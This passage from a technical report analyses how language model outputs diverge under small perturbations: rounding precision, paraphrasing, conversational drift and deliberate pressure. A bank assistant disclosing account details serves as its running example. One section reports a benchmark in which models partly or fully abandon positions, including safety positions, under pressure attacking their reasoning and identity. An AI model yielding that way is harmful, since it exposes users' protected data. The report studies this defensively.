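where e_v is the embedding of token v and p_v is its probability at temperature T. This map is smooth, and its derivative is the covariance of the token embeddings under the predicted probabilities, divided by T and multiplied by the Jacobian of the network. (This form assumes that the model uses the same vectors for input and output.)

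The formula also explains the jumps in ordinary generation. Suppose only two tokens have any real probability and their embeddings are 1 apart. The covariance factor is then p(1 − p)/T. At T = 1 it is 0.25 when the tokens are tied and 0.20 when their logits differ by 1. At T = 0.1 the values are 2.5 and 0.0005. As T approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding, and all the sensitivity concentrates at ties.

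Jones measured exponents by running a second copy of the loop very close to the first and resetting the distance between them after every step. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct ran at a temperature of about 1.55 with a small fixed vector added to its hidden states. The exponent was 0.091 per step over 2,000 steps, so small differences doubled about every 7.6 steps. At that rate, a difference of one millionth would grow to one in about 152 steps, but on this orbit it would level off sooner because the states stay within seven small groups.

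The most probable tokens nevertheless repeated the same seven-token cycle for all 2,000 steps, and only the probabilities varied irregularly. At one position in the cycle, for example, the top token's probability moved between 23.5% and 25.4% without repeating. Jones found 182 chaotic cases along a line of 1,400 temperature settings. In 65 of them the top tokens repeated exactly, so stable text is not evidence that the state behind it is stable.

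Farid states that the exponent of ordinary text generation has not been measured. Jones's result does not contradict this, because it comes from a loop in which each new vector replaces the last, so the state always has 896 coordinates. Jones describes ordinary generation, where the context grows and the model feeds back one chosen token, as a different system. The loop's behaviour also did not predict ordinary answers. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the difference vanished after adjusting for problem difficulty.

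### Divergence from arithmetic alone

Computer rounding routinely causes perturbations as small as those of Jaca and colleagues. The usual number formats are BF16 and FP16, which use 16 bits per number, and FP32, which uses 32. BF16 stores 7 bits of the fraction, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). When the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of its outputs diverged between at least two configurations in BF16 precision, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

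At one of these divergences, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second run, both were within 0.01 points of 46.65%, with "have" ahead. The first run's probabilities correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would account for the change. Such coarse spacing also produces exact ties. Du and colleagues found a margin of exactly zero at the point of divergence in 30 of the 59 maths problems on which TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 outputs diverged.

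The table shows how much accuracy and reply length varied across Yuan and colleagues' 12 configurations. AIME'24 is a maths competition with 30 problems. Accuracy figures are standard deviations in percentage points. Length figures are standard deviations in tokens, computed for each problem and then averaged over all problems.

| Model | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
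| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Length, MATH500 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Length, MATH500 | 53 | 15 | 0 |

The reasoning model's replies varied far more in length. Yuan and colleagues found that its two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities. They also allowed it up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the ordinary model. The large accuracy figure for AIME'24 is partly due to the test's small size, since each problem is worth 3.3 points.

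Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. The 100% figure comes from Qwen models that have particular trouble with 16-bit arithmetic; one of them diverged at the first token on every prompt. In the non-Qwen models, the median first divergence came after 34 to 50 tokens. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Yuan and colleagues, who counted a divergence anywhere among 12 runs and allowed much longer replies.

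Diverging text does not always change the answer. In the earlier comparison, Qwen2.5-3B solved only about a quarter of 100 maths problems, and its answers switched between right and wrong on 19 of them. Llama-3.2-3B answered 66% correctly, and Du and colleagues found switches on only 2% of problems.

When Jones changed only the batch layout for three reasoning models using ordinary sampling, between 10% and 22% of their answers to maths word problems changed. All 132 changed answers came from problems on which at least one run reached its length limit, and none changed in the 477 cases where both runs finished in time. But when Jones raised one model's limit to 4,096 steps, 17.2% of its answers to 128 problems still changed, so answers from finished runs may also change when the reasoning needs more steps.

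Jones also tested whether a stable loop absorbs rounding error. With 64-bit arithmetic, changing the batch layout made 190 of 192 chaotic loops diverge by more than 1%, while 182 of 192 periodic loops stayed within 1%. But in BF16, both kinds diverged within a step or two. Contraction shrinks existing errors, but two runs will still diverge if each step adds a large new error.

### Remedies for rounding

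The most reliable remedy is to use FP32 throughout. When Du and colleagues did this in both of their runs, all outputs agreed, but FP32 takes about twice the memory. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time for the calculations. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged across configurations.

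Du and colleagues tried a repair that needs less computation. It recalculates only the final logits in FP32, and only when the margin is below 0.001. For TinyLlama on maths problems, this raised the share of identical outputs from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recalculating the logits at every step gave only 60% and took about 2.5 times as long. Recalculating the final normalisation as well reduced agreement to 44%. More precision can reduce agreement because it also changes steps where the two runs already agreed, creating differences that later tokens can amplify.

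The repair raised agreement by 36 points for Llama-3.2-3B but by only 3 for Qwen2.5-3B on the same GPU. It stopped helping in batches of eight and could not undo differences that had built up in earlier layers. In 29 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging outputs, the margin at the point of divergence was above the threshold, so the repair never started.

All these methods shrink the perturbation but don't change how sensitive the model is to it. For example, a bank that runs its assistant in FP32 can reproduce a reply for an audit, but a customer who rewords the request may still get a different reply.

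### A bound for chain-of-thought reasoning

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, set out to prove that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a change in the prompt. They represent the prompt as one vector x and write each reasoning step as h(k) = f(h(k−1), x), starting from h(0) = 0. In this report's notation, they assume that a step multiplies a difference in h by at most q and adds at most c times the difference in x. If the prompt changes by δ, the states after K steps differ by at most

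(A·q^K + c·(1 − q^K)/(1 − q))·‖δ‖,

where A is the largest ratio of the first state's change to the prompt's change. This is the earlier bound for a lasting input difference, because the model rereads the altered prompt at every step.

Wang and colleagues assume that q is below 1. Under their definitions, the bound then rises as K grows, although they conclude that it falls. Both runs start from the zero state, so the first step can separate them by at most c·‖δ‖, and A cannot exceed c. Since c is no larger than c/(1 − q), the bound rises towards c/(1 − q). For q = 0.5 and A = c = 1, it is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 2 in the limit. This limit is consistent with their second conclusion, that even endless reasoning is not guaranteed to remove the prompt's effect.

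If q is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. Applying the inequality repeatedly from a shared starting state gives a bound of c·(q^K − 1)/(q − 1) after K steps. For q = 1.1 and c = 1, this is about 36 after 16 steps and 1,164 after 50. The runs may still stay close, since this is only an upper bound, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that they will.

The choice of tokens creates a more basic difficulty. If a reasoning step is written text, an arbitrarily small change in h near a tie between tokens can produce different text and a very different next state, so no finite q holds for all pairs of states. The assumption could hold in a region where every margin stays large, but only if the reasoning can be shown to stay in that region. Wang and colleagues also fit q to observed runs, but this does not establish a bound for other runs.

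Their experiments instead gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different prompts and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is zero when all answers agree. Answers varied more when the prompts' embeddings differed more, with a correlation of 0.62. In tests that asked for between 1 and 16 reasoning steps, agreement generally improved with more steps and then levelled off.

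This is evidence that longer reasoning is associated with more consistent answers in these models, but it is not evidence of contraction. Answers can agree even when the hidden states and reasoning differ. Accuracy also affects consistency, because correct answers to the same question agree automatically. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B was right 77.2% of the time and had an entropy of 0.097, while Llama2-7B was right 14.2% of the time and had an entropy of 0.475. Models also did not always use the number of steps they were instructed to use, so the number depended on the model and the question.

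### A measurement procedure

Someone who wants to measure divergence in a particular model could proceed as follows.

1. Record the model version, number format, GPUs, batch layout and decoding rule, and run the unchanged prompt several times. Under greedy decoding the outputs should be identical. If they differ, use their first-divergence times as a baseline.
2. Add random perturbations of several sizes to the embeddings. Keep the sizes at which the hidden states respond in proportion, above the level of rounding error and below the size that changes the first token.
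3. For each pair of runs, record the margin and the hidden-state distance at every token, and the first token that differs. Report the distribution of first-divergence times, the length limit and the share of pairs that reached it without diverging.
4. Repeat the comparison with both runs reading the same recorded text, to separate the model's sensitivity at each step from the feedback of earlier differences.
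5. Fit an exponent only if the distance grows steadily over many steps before it saturates.

Jones made a comparison like the one in step 4 for a reasoning method that feeds averaged embeddings back into the model. Changing the batch size altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 maths word problems. When both runs received the same recorded averages, only 6% of the answers changed, so most of the changes depended on the feedback.

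Saturation can produce a meaningless exponent. Suppose the distance between two runs stays at 0.001 for 60 tokens, then jumps to 0.5 and stays there. The average growth rate is 0.10 per token if we stop at the jump and 0.03 if we stop after 200 tokens. With an initial distance of 0.0001 and the same jump to 0.5 at token 60, the rate up to the jump would be 0.14. The result depends on the initial distance and stopping point the tester chooses, even though the texts diverge at the same token in every case.

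The choice of distance affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. Jaca and colleagues compared hidden states over sliding windows of 16 tokens. Averaging over such a window turns a jump at one token into a rise over 16, which can look like gradual growth. When they compared embeddings of whole sentences instead, the divergence became smoother for the same reason. A position-by-position distance has the opposite fault, because one extra word can make two nearly identical texts look unrelated. (Whether diverging texts still mean the same needs a separate test.)

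Rounding error can also make a system look chaotic when it isn't. If each run carries rounding noise of relative size σ and the tester resets the distance between runs to ε after every step, Jones estimates that the measured exponent will be about ln(√2·σ/ε) whenever that value exceeds the true exponent. With σ = 10^−6 and ε = 10^−7, this gives a false exponent of 2.65 per step. Repeating the test with a larger ε reveals the error, since a true exponent does not depend on ε. Jones traced falsely positive exponents in early runs of models with about 70 billion parameters to one normalisation step computed in 32-bit rather than 64-bit arithmetic.

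With random sampling, a model's answers differ between runs even when nothing has changed. Yuan and colleagues measured how much DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy on AIME'24 varied across hardware configurations when they sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 problems. The standard deviation was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, whereas rounding error would cause more variation in BF16, the less precise format. Independent random draws alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points.

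The same problem arises when comparing individual replies. If two independent draws from the same next-token distribution agree 95% of the time, half of all pairs of replies to an identical prompt diverge within 14 tokens. If the bank compared one reply to the original request with one reply to a reworded request, it would mistake this randomness for sensitivity to wording. It should sample many replies to each version and attribute to the rewording only the divergence beyond that among replies to the same version.

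## Testing whether behaviour, rather than wording, stays the same

The bank cares about whether the assistant's decision has changed, and measuring when two texts diverge is not enough to determine that. One test is to label each reply, for example as "declined" or "answered", and compare how often each label occurs under two wordings of a request. With only two labels, the total variation between the label distributions is the difference between the two answer rates. If the assistant answers 1% of the time under one wording and 4% under the other, the total variation is 0.03.

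Grouping texts under labels cannot increase the total variation. Two wordings may never produce the same reply, so that the total variation between the texts is 1, while the labels have the same distribution. Behaviour can therefore be stable when tested on labels even though every comparison of texts shows divergence.

### Contraction for a random process

Suppose, as a simplification, that the assistant's behaviour is a Markov chain, meaning that what it does at each turn depends only on what it did at the turn before. After declining, it declines again with probability 0.95 and answers with probability 0.05. After answering, it answers again with probability 0.80 and declines with probability 0.20.

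The Dobrushin coefficient η of a Markov chain is the largest total variation between the next-state distributions of any two states. Let K stand for one step of the chain. For any two distributions μ and ν over the current state,

TV(μK, νK) ≤ η·TV(μ, ν).

So η is the Lipschitz constant of the step that updates the probabilities, measured in total variation, and the chain contracts if η is below 1. Here η = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

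In one conversation the assistant has just declined, and in another it has just answered. One turn later, the chances that it answers are 0.05 and 0.80. After two turns they are 0.09 and 0.65, and after ten turns 0.19 and 0.25. The gap shrinks by a quarter each turn, and both chances approach 0.20. The chain contracts quickly, but even a conversation that began with a refusal approaches a rate of disclosure that no bank would accept.

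The earlier bound for a changed map also applies here. If pressure from the customer raises the chance of answering by 0.02 at every turn, whatever the assistant did before, the long-run rate can move by at most 0.02/(1 − 0.75) = 0.08. In this example it rises by exactly that much, from 0.20 to 0.28.

An assistant reads the whole conversation, so its last decision alone does not determine the next one. Taking the full text as the state instead makes the coefficient useless. Greedy decoding gives each text one successor, so the total variation between two next-state distributions is either 0 or 1, and η is 1 unless the model turns every text into the same one. η is also 1 with sampling if the context keeps all earlier tokens. We could use a summary such as the label as the state, but a coefficient estimated from average label transitions may hide conversations that behave quite differently.

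A contraction coefficient also has to be strictly below 1 to be informative about a model, because no Markov chain can increase the total variation distance between two distributions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for KL divergence.

### Paraphrase tests

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewording a question changes whether a model gets it right. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following tips such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone. Faghih and colleagues dropped any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that both versions asked for the same thing and a separate model found that each implied the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this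 filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

Thirteen models answered the questions with deterministic decoding, so sampling added no variation. The table gives the results for two of them, in per cent. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems.

| Model | Test | Original wording | Average over wordings | Correct on every wording |
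|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 61.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | GSM8K | 94.2 | 88.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | MATH-500 | 92.5 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | TruthfulQA | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.8 |
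| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | MATH-500 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

On GSM8K, rewording the questions lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy by 4.3 points, but the model answered every wording correctly for only 70% of the questions. The gap between average accuracy and accuracy on every wording was wider for small models. Qwen3-0.6B scored 62.7% on the original wordings, 58.3% on average and 22.2% on every wording. Qwen3-32B was more consistent when allowed to reason before answering, though its two TruthfulQA results cover different numbers of questions (388 without reasoning and 275 with it). All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

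The last column, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, depends on how many wordings the tester tries. Adding wordings can lower this share but not raise it, so a report should state how many were used. GSM8K questions had about eight paraphrases each. If GPT-4.1's errors had been independent across wordings, it would have answered only about 36% of the questions correctly in every wording. It achieved 70%, which means that its errors cluster on certain questions.

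Bad paraphrases also lower measured consistency. People disagreed with the filter on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If 7.6% of the retained paraphrases had changed the meaning, and these were spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter in which GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which a model's majority result over the paraphrases differed from its result on the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. Bad paraphrases therefore seem to explain a substantial part of the inconsistency measured in GPT-4.1, the stronger model, but little of that in Llama-3 8B.

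Most models answered some questions correctly only after a rewording, which suggested that a model might do better if it paraphrased the question before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, paraphrasing first raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but most of them also attempted more questions and got more wrong. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its incorrect ones from 39.5% to 68.2%.

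### Stable averages and unstable cases

When a tester rewords a set of questions, the change in average accuracy is the share of questions the model newly gets right minus the share it no longer gets right. Inconsistency depends on the sum of these shares. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and by majority over the paraphrases, but its result changed on 23.1% of the questions. It no longer got 5.7% right, newly got a different 5.7% right, and switched between a wrong answer and no answer on nearly 12%.

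In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water or an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Models often chose the person or animal even when it was in little danger, a pattern that Li and colleagues call protection mode.

A language model rewrote each of the 285 prompts once to test whether the result depended on wording. Two other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording, and 262 passed. Four models then answered each rewrite four times. The share of replies that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

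That is evidence against a large average shift for three of the models. For Jev 1.13, which outputs a choice rather than text, the interval ran from −22 to +10 points, so the check could have missed a substantial shift. The average can also stay the same while results on many individual prompts change. GLM 5.3 Flash put the person or animal first at least once in four replies on 105 of the 262 original prompts (40.08%) and on the same number of rewrites. Those could be rewrites of the same 105 prompts or of 105 entirely different ones.

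Comparing individual replies would not show whether wording affected the choice, because these models used random sampling. When given the same original prompt four times, GLM 5.3 Flash switched between the two choices on 37.5% of prompts, and MiniMax M3 did so on 75%. Four replies per prompt are too few to separate this variation from an effect of wording.

### Drift in long conversations

Over a long conversation, the instruction can stay fixed while everything after it pulls the other way. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured this pull as a distance from GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference for behaviour that keeps to the original goal. At each turn, the tested model and the reference read the same conversation. The drift D(t) is the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Dongre and colleagues describe it with the recurrence

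D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − δ(t),

where g is the systematic change and δ(t) is the effect of reminding the model of its goal.

In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit, while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. Over eight turns the drift went up and down, but its running average levelled off at about 15 for Llama-3.1-70B and 17.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

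Dongre and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the change in drift from one turn to the next, D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t), and estimated the plateau as −a/b. This rearranges to D(t+1) = a + (1 + b)·D(t), so 1 + b acts as the contraction factor for drift, and its absolute value must be below 1 for drift to settle at the plateau.

| Model | Condition | Slope b | Implied factor 1 + b | Estimated plateau |
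|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.957 | 0.043 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | −0.250 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No reminders | −1.049 | −0.049 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reminders | −1.007 | −0.007 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No reminders | −1.432 | −0.432 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reminders | −2.444 | −1.444 | 17.6 |

They interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force that pulls drift back to its plateau, but a slope of −1 means that the drift at the next turn does not depend on the drift at this one. Independent random numbers around a fixed level would also give a slope of −1, and the fitted line would explain half the variance in the changes. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the slope was −1.049 and the line explained 49%, so the data fit a restoring force no better than they fit fresh noise at every turn. An eight-turn conversation also supplies only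 seven changes to fit. The slope of −2.444 contradicts the theory, since deviations from the plateau would then grow by 44% per turn while alternating in sign.

Reminders lowered the estimated plateau for one Llama model and raised it for the other. A second experiment gave better evidence that reminders help. In it, the models played customers with a fixed goal in simulated retail and airline conversations. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A judge model also rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile, goal and conversation, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

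Even a well-measured plateau would show only that the distance from the reference stays bounded. Two conversations can both stay at a distance of 15 from the reference and be far from each other, just as two points 15 centimetres from a centre can be 30 centimetres apart. Contraction concerns the gap between the two conversations, so a tester could look for it by giving two copies of a model different histories, continuing both with the same user messages, and estimating the gap between their label distributions at each turn. In the two-state example above, that gap falls from 1 to 0.06 in ten turns. If the gap levelled off well above zero, the early difference would still be affecting behaviour, even if the drift from the reference looked flat.

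### Repeated paraphrasing ends in short cycles

A simpler long-run experiment repeatedly feeds a model only its own previous output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase each result in turn, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. They scored this resemblance as 1 minus the average edit distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that 1 would mean an exact repeat. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. This two-round pattern persisted when they switched at random among four prompts or rotated among four models.

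Geng and colleagues ran similar chains for 50 rounds. In one example with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B, given the same first sentence, settled into a different pair of sentences. In one, a story "commences", and in the other, a narrative "begins".

Greedy decoding must eventually cycle if replies have a maximum length, because there are only finitely many possible texts and a fixed rule determines each from the last. The notable result is how short the cycles are and how soon they start. With sampling, Geng and colleagues saw many more distinct sentences before any recurred, and whole paragraphs rarely repeated within 50 rounds. They also point out that such a chain need not approach a single long-run distribution, since it may contain several separate sets of texts that it cannot leave once it enters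 them, or it may alternate for ever.

If a map F keeps turning text a into b and b into a, a single step of F cannot be a contraction, because the distance between F(a) and F(b) equals the distance between a and b in every metric. The behaviour may still be perfectly consistent, since the texts differ only in using "begin" or "start", which mean the same here. Sentences with different meanings should not all end in the same cycle, because a good paraphraser keeps those meanings apart. Incremental stability would require two wordings of one sentence to converge, which a single chain of paraphrases cannot establish.

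### Deliberate pressure

Paraphrases are neutral changes, but some users pressure a model to change its position. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) introduces a benchmark for pressure that attacks the basis of a model's position rather than offering evidence against it. The messages cast doubt on whether anyone can know anything, whether values have any force, whether the model's reasoning has authority, or whether the model has a lasting identity that could hold a commitment. The benchmark has 90 items on factual, ethical, safety-related, social and self-descriptive topics, each in three versions: one without pressure, one with pressure in a single message, and one with pressure throughout a four-turn conversation.

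GPT-4o compared each pressured reply with the reply to the unpressured version and scored it as holding the position, partly giving way or fully giving way. When the pressure came in a single message, Nemotron 3 Super 120B gave way at least partly on 23.3% of items, the lowest share of any model, and Ministral 8B on 86.7%, the highest. Models gave way fully on between 1.1% and 12.2% of items.

In most of the cases the benchmark counts, therefore, the model gave way only partly, and these are the cases where the labels are least certain. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 77.6% of 152 replies about whether the model had given way at all. Two people agreed on 70% of a subset of 30. Small differences between models may therefore not be real, though large ones probably are.

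Au and Noronha also tested four of the models as the conversation continued. Compared with the single message, Mistral Small 3.1 recovered on 50.9% of items and got worse on 5.3%, while Nemotron recovered on 11.8% and got worse on 31.6%. They conclude that resistance to one message does not predict resistance to several. The recovery figures need adjusting, however, because a model can only recover where it has given way. Nemotron had given way on 23.6% of items in this test, so it recovered on about half of those. Its 31.6% rate of getting worse is more troubling, because continued pressure moved it further from its original position on that share of all items.

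The bank would want its assistant to keep refusing under such pressure when someone asks for another customer's details. But a low rate of giving way could also come from a model that never changes its answer, and the benchmark has no matching items in which the user gives a good reason to change it.

### When contraction erases the goal

As with the recurrent networks above, contraction would erase earlier instructions along with earlier pressure. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, argues from this that long chains of reasoning must fail. Let G be a statement that is equally likely to be true or false, and suppose the model has to keep track of which it is. Let P(t) and Q(t) be the distributions of the model's state after t steps when G is true and when G is false, respectively. The best possible guess about G from the state is right with probability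 ½ + ½·TV(P(t), Q(t)), where TV is the total variation distance, so this distance measures how well G can still be inferred from the state.

If every step is a contraction with Dobrushin coefficient η below 1, then

TV(P(t), Q(t)) ≤ η^t·TV(P(0), Q(0)).

With η = 0.99 and an initial total variation of 0.9, the bound falls below 0.1 after 219 steps. From then on, even the best guess is right less than 55% of the time. Liao concludes that a long task must be split into segments, with a step between them that consolidates or resets the state.

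The mathematics is standard and correct, but Liao explicitly assumes the contraction rather than deriving a coefficient below 1 from how a transformer works. The assumption is doubtful for a model that keeps its whole prompt in context, because if the prompt differs between the two cases, the total variation distance between the contexts stays at 1. The model may stop using an old instruction, but the instruction remains available, much as recall keeps the question available to a looped transformer. The assumption is more plausible for a recurrent model with a fixed-size state, or for an agent that replaces old text with summaries.

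Liao's experiments do not measure the coefficient for a language model. Some are simulations in which Liao sets the noise directly. The others place Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in a text-based navigation game, with and without periodic resets. The agents with resets explored more rooms and backtracked less, but they also had a rule that removed repeated moves within a segment, which would increase exploration by itself. Both agents also reused stored model outputs whenever the room and the available actions were the same. If that included return visits, an agent without the rule would repeat its old choice whenever it returned to a room and so go in circles, whether or not its state lost information. Liao proposes a more direct test, which is to measure how well the state at each step predicts G and fit the rate of decay.

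### Insensitive to what is irrelevant, sensitive to what is relevant

The bank needs the gap between two conversations to close when they differ only in tone, wording or persistence. It needs the gap to stay open when they differ in whose account the customer is asking about. A single contraction factor for all differences cannot express this. A usable requirement consists of two lists of paired conversations and two thresholds, for example:

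- For pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, the total variation between the label distributions is at most 0.01.
- For pairs that differ in a relevant way, it is at least 0.95.

An assistant that always declines meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second, while one that agrees to whatever the customer last asked for may do the reverse.

Li and colleagues' study shows why both lists are necessary. Besides their 285 main prompts, they wrote ten in which the person or animal is in more danger than the object, for example a cat falling from a high balcony while a cup falls into a padded box. The share of replies that dealt with the person or animal first rose from 7% on the main prompts to 100% on these ten for Claude Sonnet 5, from 31% to 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 79% to 100% for Jev 1.13, and from 0% to 100% for four human raters. Jev's choice therefore depended much less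 on who was in danger than Claude's did, although a paraphrase test on the main prompts had found no reliable shift in either of Jev's averages. The comparison is rough because the ten prompts cover fewer situations than the main ones. Li and colleagues claim only that the object in the main prompts faces the greater immediate damage, not that saving it first is morally right.

The researchers found a similar imbalance in the models' reasoning. They stopped four models' written reasoning at a fixed point, inserted one sentence and let the models continue. A general rule that people or animals come before property raised the share of replies that chose the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points. A reminder of the actual risks moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. The scene was the same in each case, so the rule added no information about it.

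Checking the two conditions takes many replies. If the assistant never answers a forbidden request in 300 independent replies to one wording, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for that wording is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce no failures only 4.9% of the time. Testing 1,000 wordings this way takes 300,000 replies. Testing fewer replies per wording gives a good estimate of the average failure rate across wordings, but that average can be low even if a few wordings usually fail.

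Someone also has to decide what goes on each list. A customer's claim to be in a hurry is irrelevant to whether the assistant may disclose an account, but proof that the customer holds a power of attorney is relevant, even if the customer provides it after ten turns of argument that the assistant was right to resist.

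## Keeping small errors small when a network acts in an environment

When a network steers a robot or calls software tools, its actions affect its next input, so a small mistake at one step perturbs the input at the next. Some of the sharpest theorems about incremental stability concern this setting, particularly networks trained to copy an expert.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to copy an expert. The developer records the states the expert met and the actions they took, then trains a network to predict the action from the state. For example, recordings of a driver who always keeps to the centre of the lane don't show how to return from the edge. A network trained on them may drift slightly, reach a position it has no examples for, and make a larger mistake there. This growth of small errors over a run is called compounding error.

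### Why the learned loop has to be stable

A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action. Let F(x, u) be the environment's next state, π* the expert's policy and π̂ the learned one. Suppose that the environment and the learned policy together contract with factor q, that changing the action changes the next state by at most c times as much, and that the two policies differ by at most e at every state the expert visits. Write x̂ for the network's state and x* for the expert's. Inserting the term F(x*, π̂(x*)), in which the network acts at the expert's state, gives

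d(k+1) ≤ ‖F(x̂, π̂(x̂)) − F(x*, π̂(x*))‖ + ‖F(x*, π̂(x*)) − F(x*, π*(x*))‖ ≤ q·d(k) + c·e.

This is the recursion for a lasting disturbance, so two runs from the same start stay within c·e/(1 − q) of each other however long the task lasts. If q is above 1, there is no such limit. At q = 1.1, for example, an early error can grow 117-fold in 50 steps.

The bound uses the action error only at the expert's states, which the training data cover. If we know only that the expert's loop contracts, we have to insert F(x̂, π*(x̂)) instead, and the bound then depends on the error at states the network visits, where there may be no data. Suppose that error is e + 0.2·d at distance d from the expert's path. With q = 0.9 and c = 1, the recursion becomes d(k+1) ≤ 1.1·d(k) + e, which no longer guarantees that d stays bounded.

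*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a version of the first bound for the total cost of a task. If the learned loop is stable with factor q and overshoot C, and the learned policy has Lipschitz constant L, the extra cost is at most C·(2 + L)/(1 − q) times the error on the expert's states.

### Stable environment, stable expert, unstable copy

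Their main theorem shows that a learner may be unable to achieve this stability. The theorem assumes an environment that is incrementally stable on its own, so the effect of any disturbance dies out if nobody acts. The environment is also stable with the expert in control, and both the expert and the environment are smooth. Even so, for any learner of a certain kind, there is a case in which the error over H steps is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the learned policy must be. In one version of the theorem, the training error falls as 1/n with n demonstrations, so a task 100 steps longer would need about 132 times as many demonstrations to keep this lower bound the same.

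The proof rests on two environments that look identical in the demonstrations. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.4, they behave as follows when nobody acts:

- Environment A: x₁ becomes 1.4·x₁ + 0.6·x₂, and x₂ becomes −0.6·x₁ + 0.2·x₂.
- Environment B: x₁ becomes −0.9·x₁ + 0.6·x₂, and x₂ becomes 0.2·x₂.

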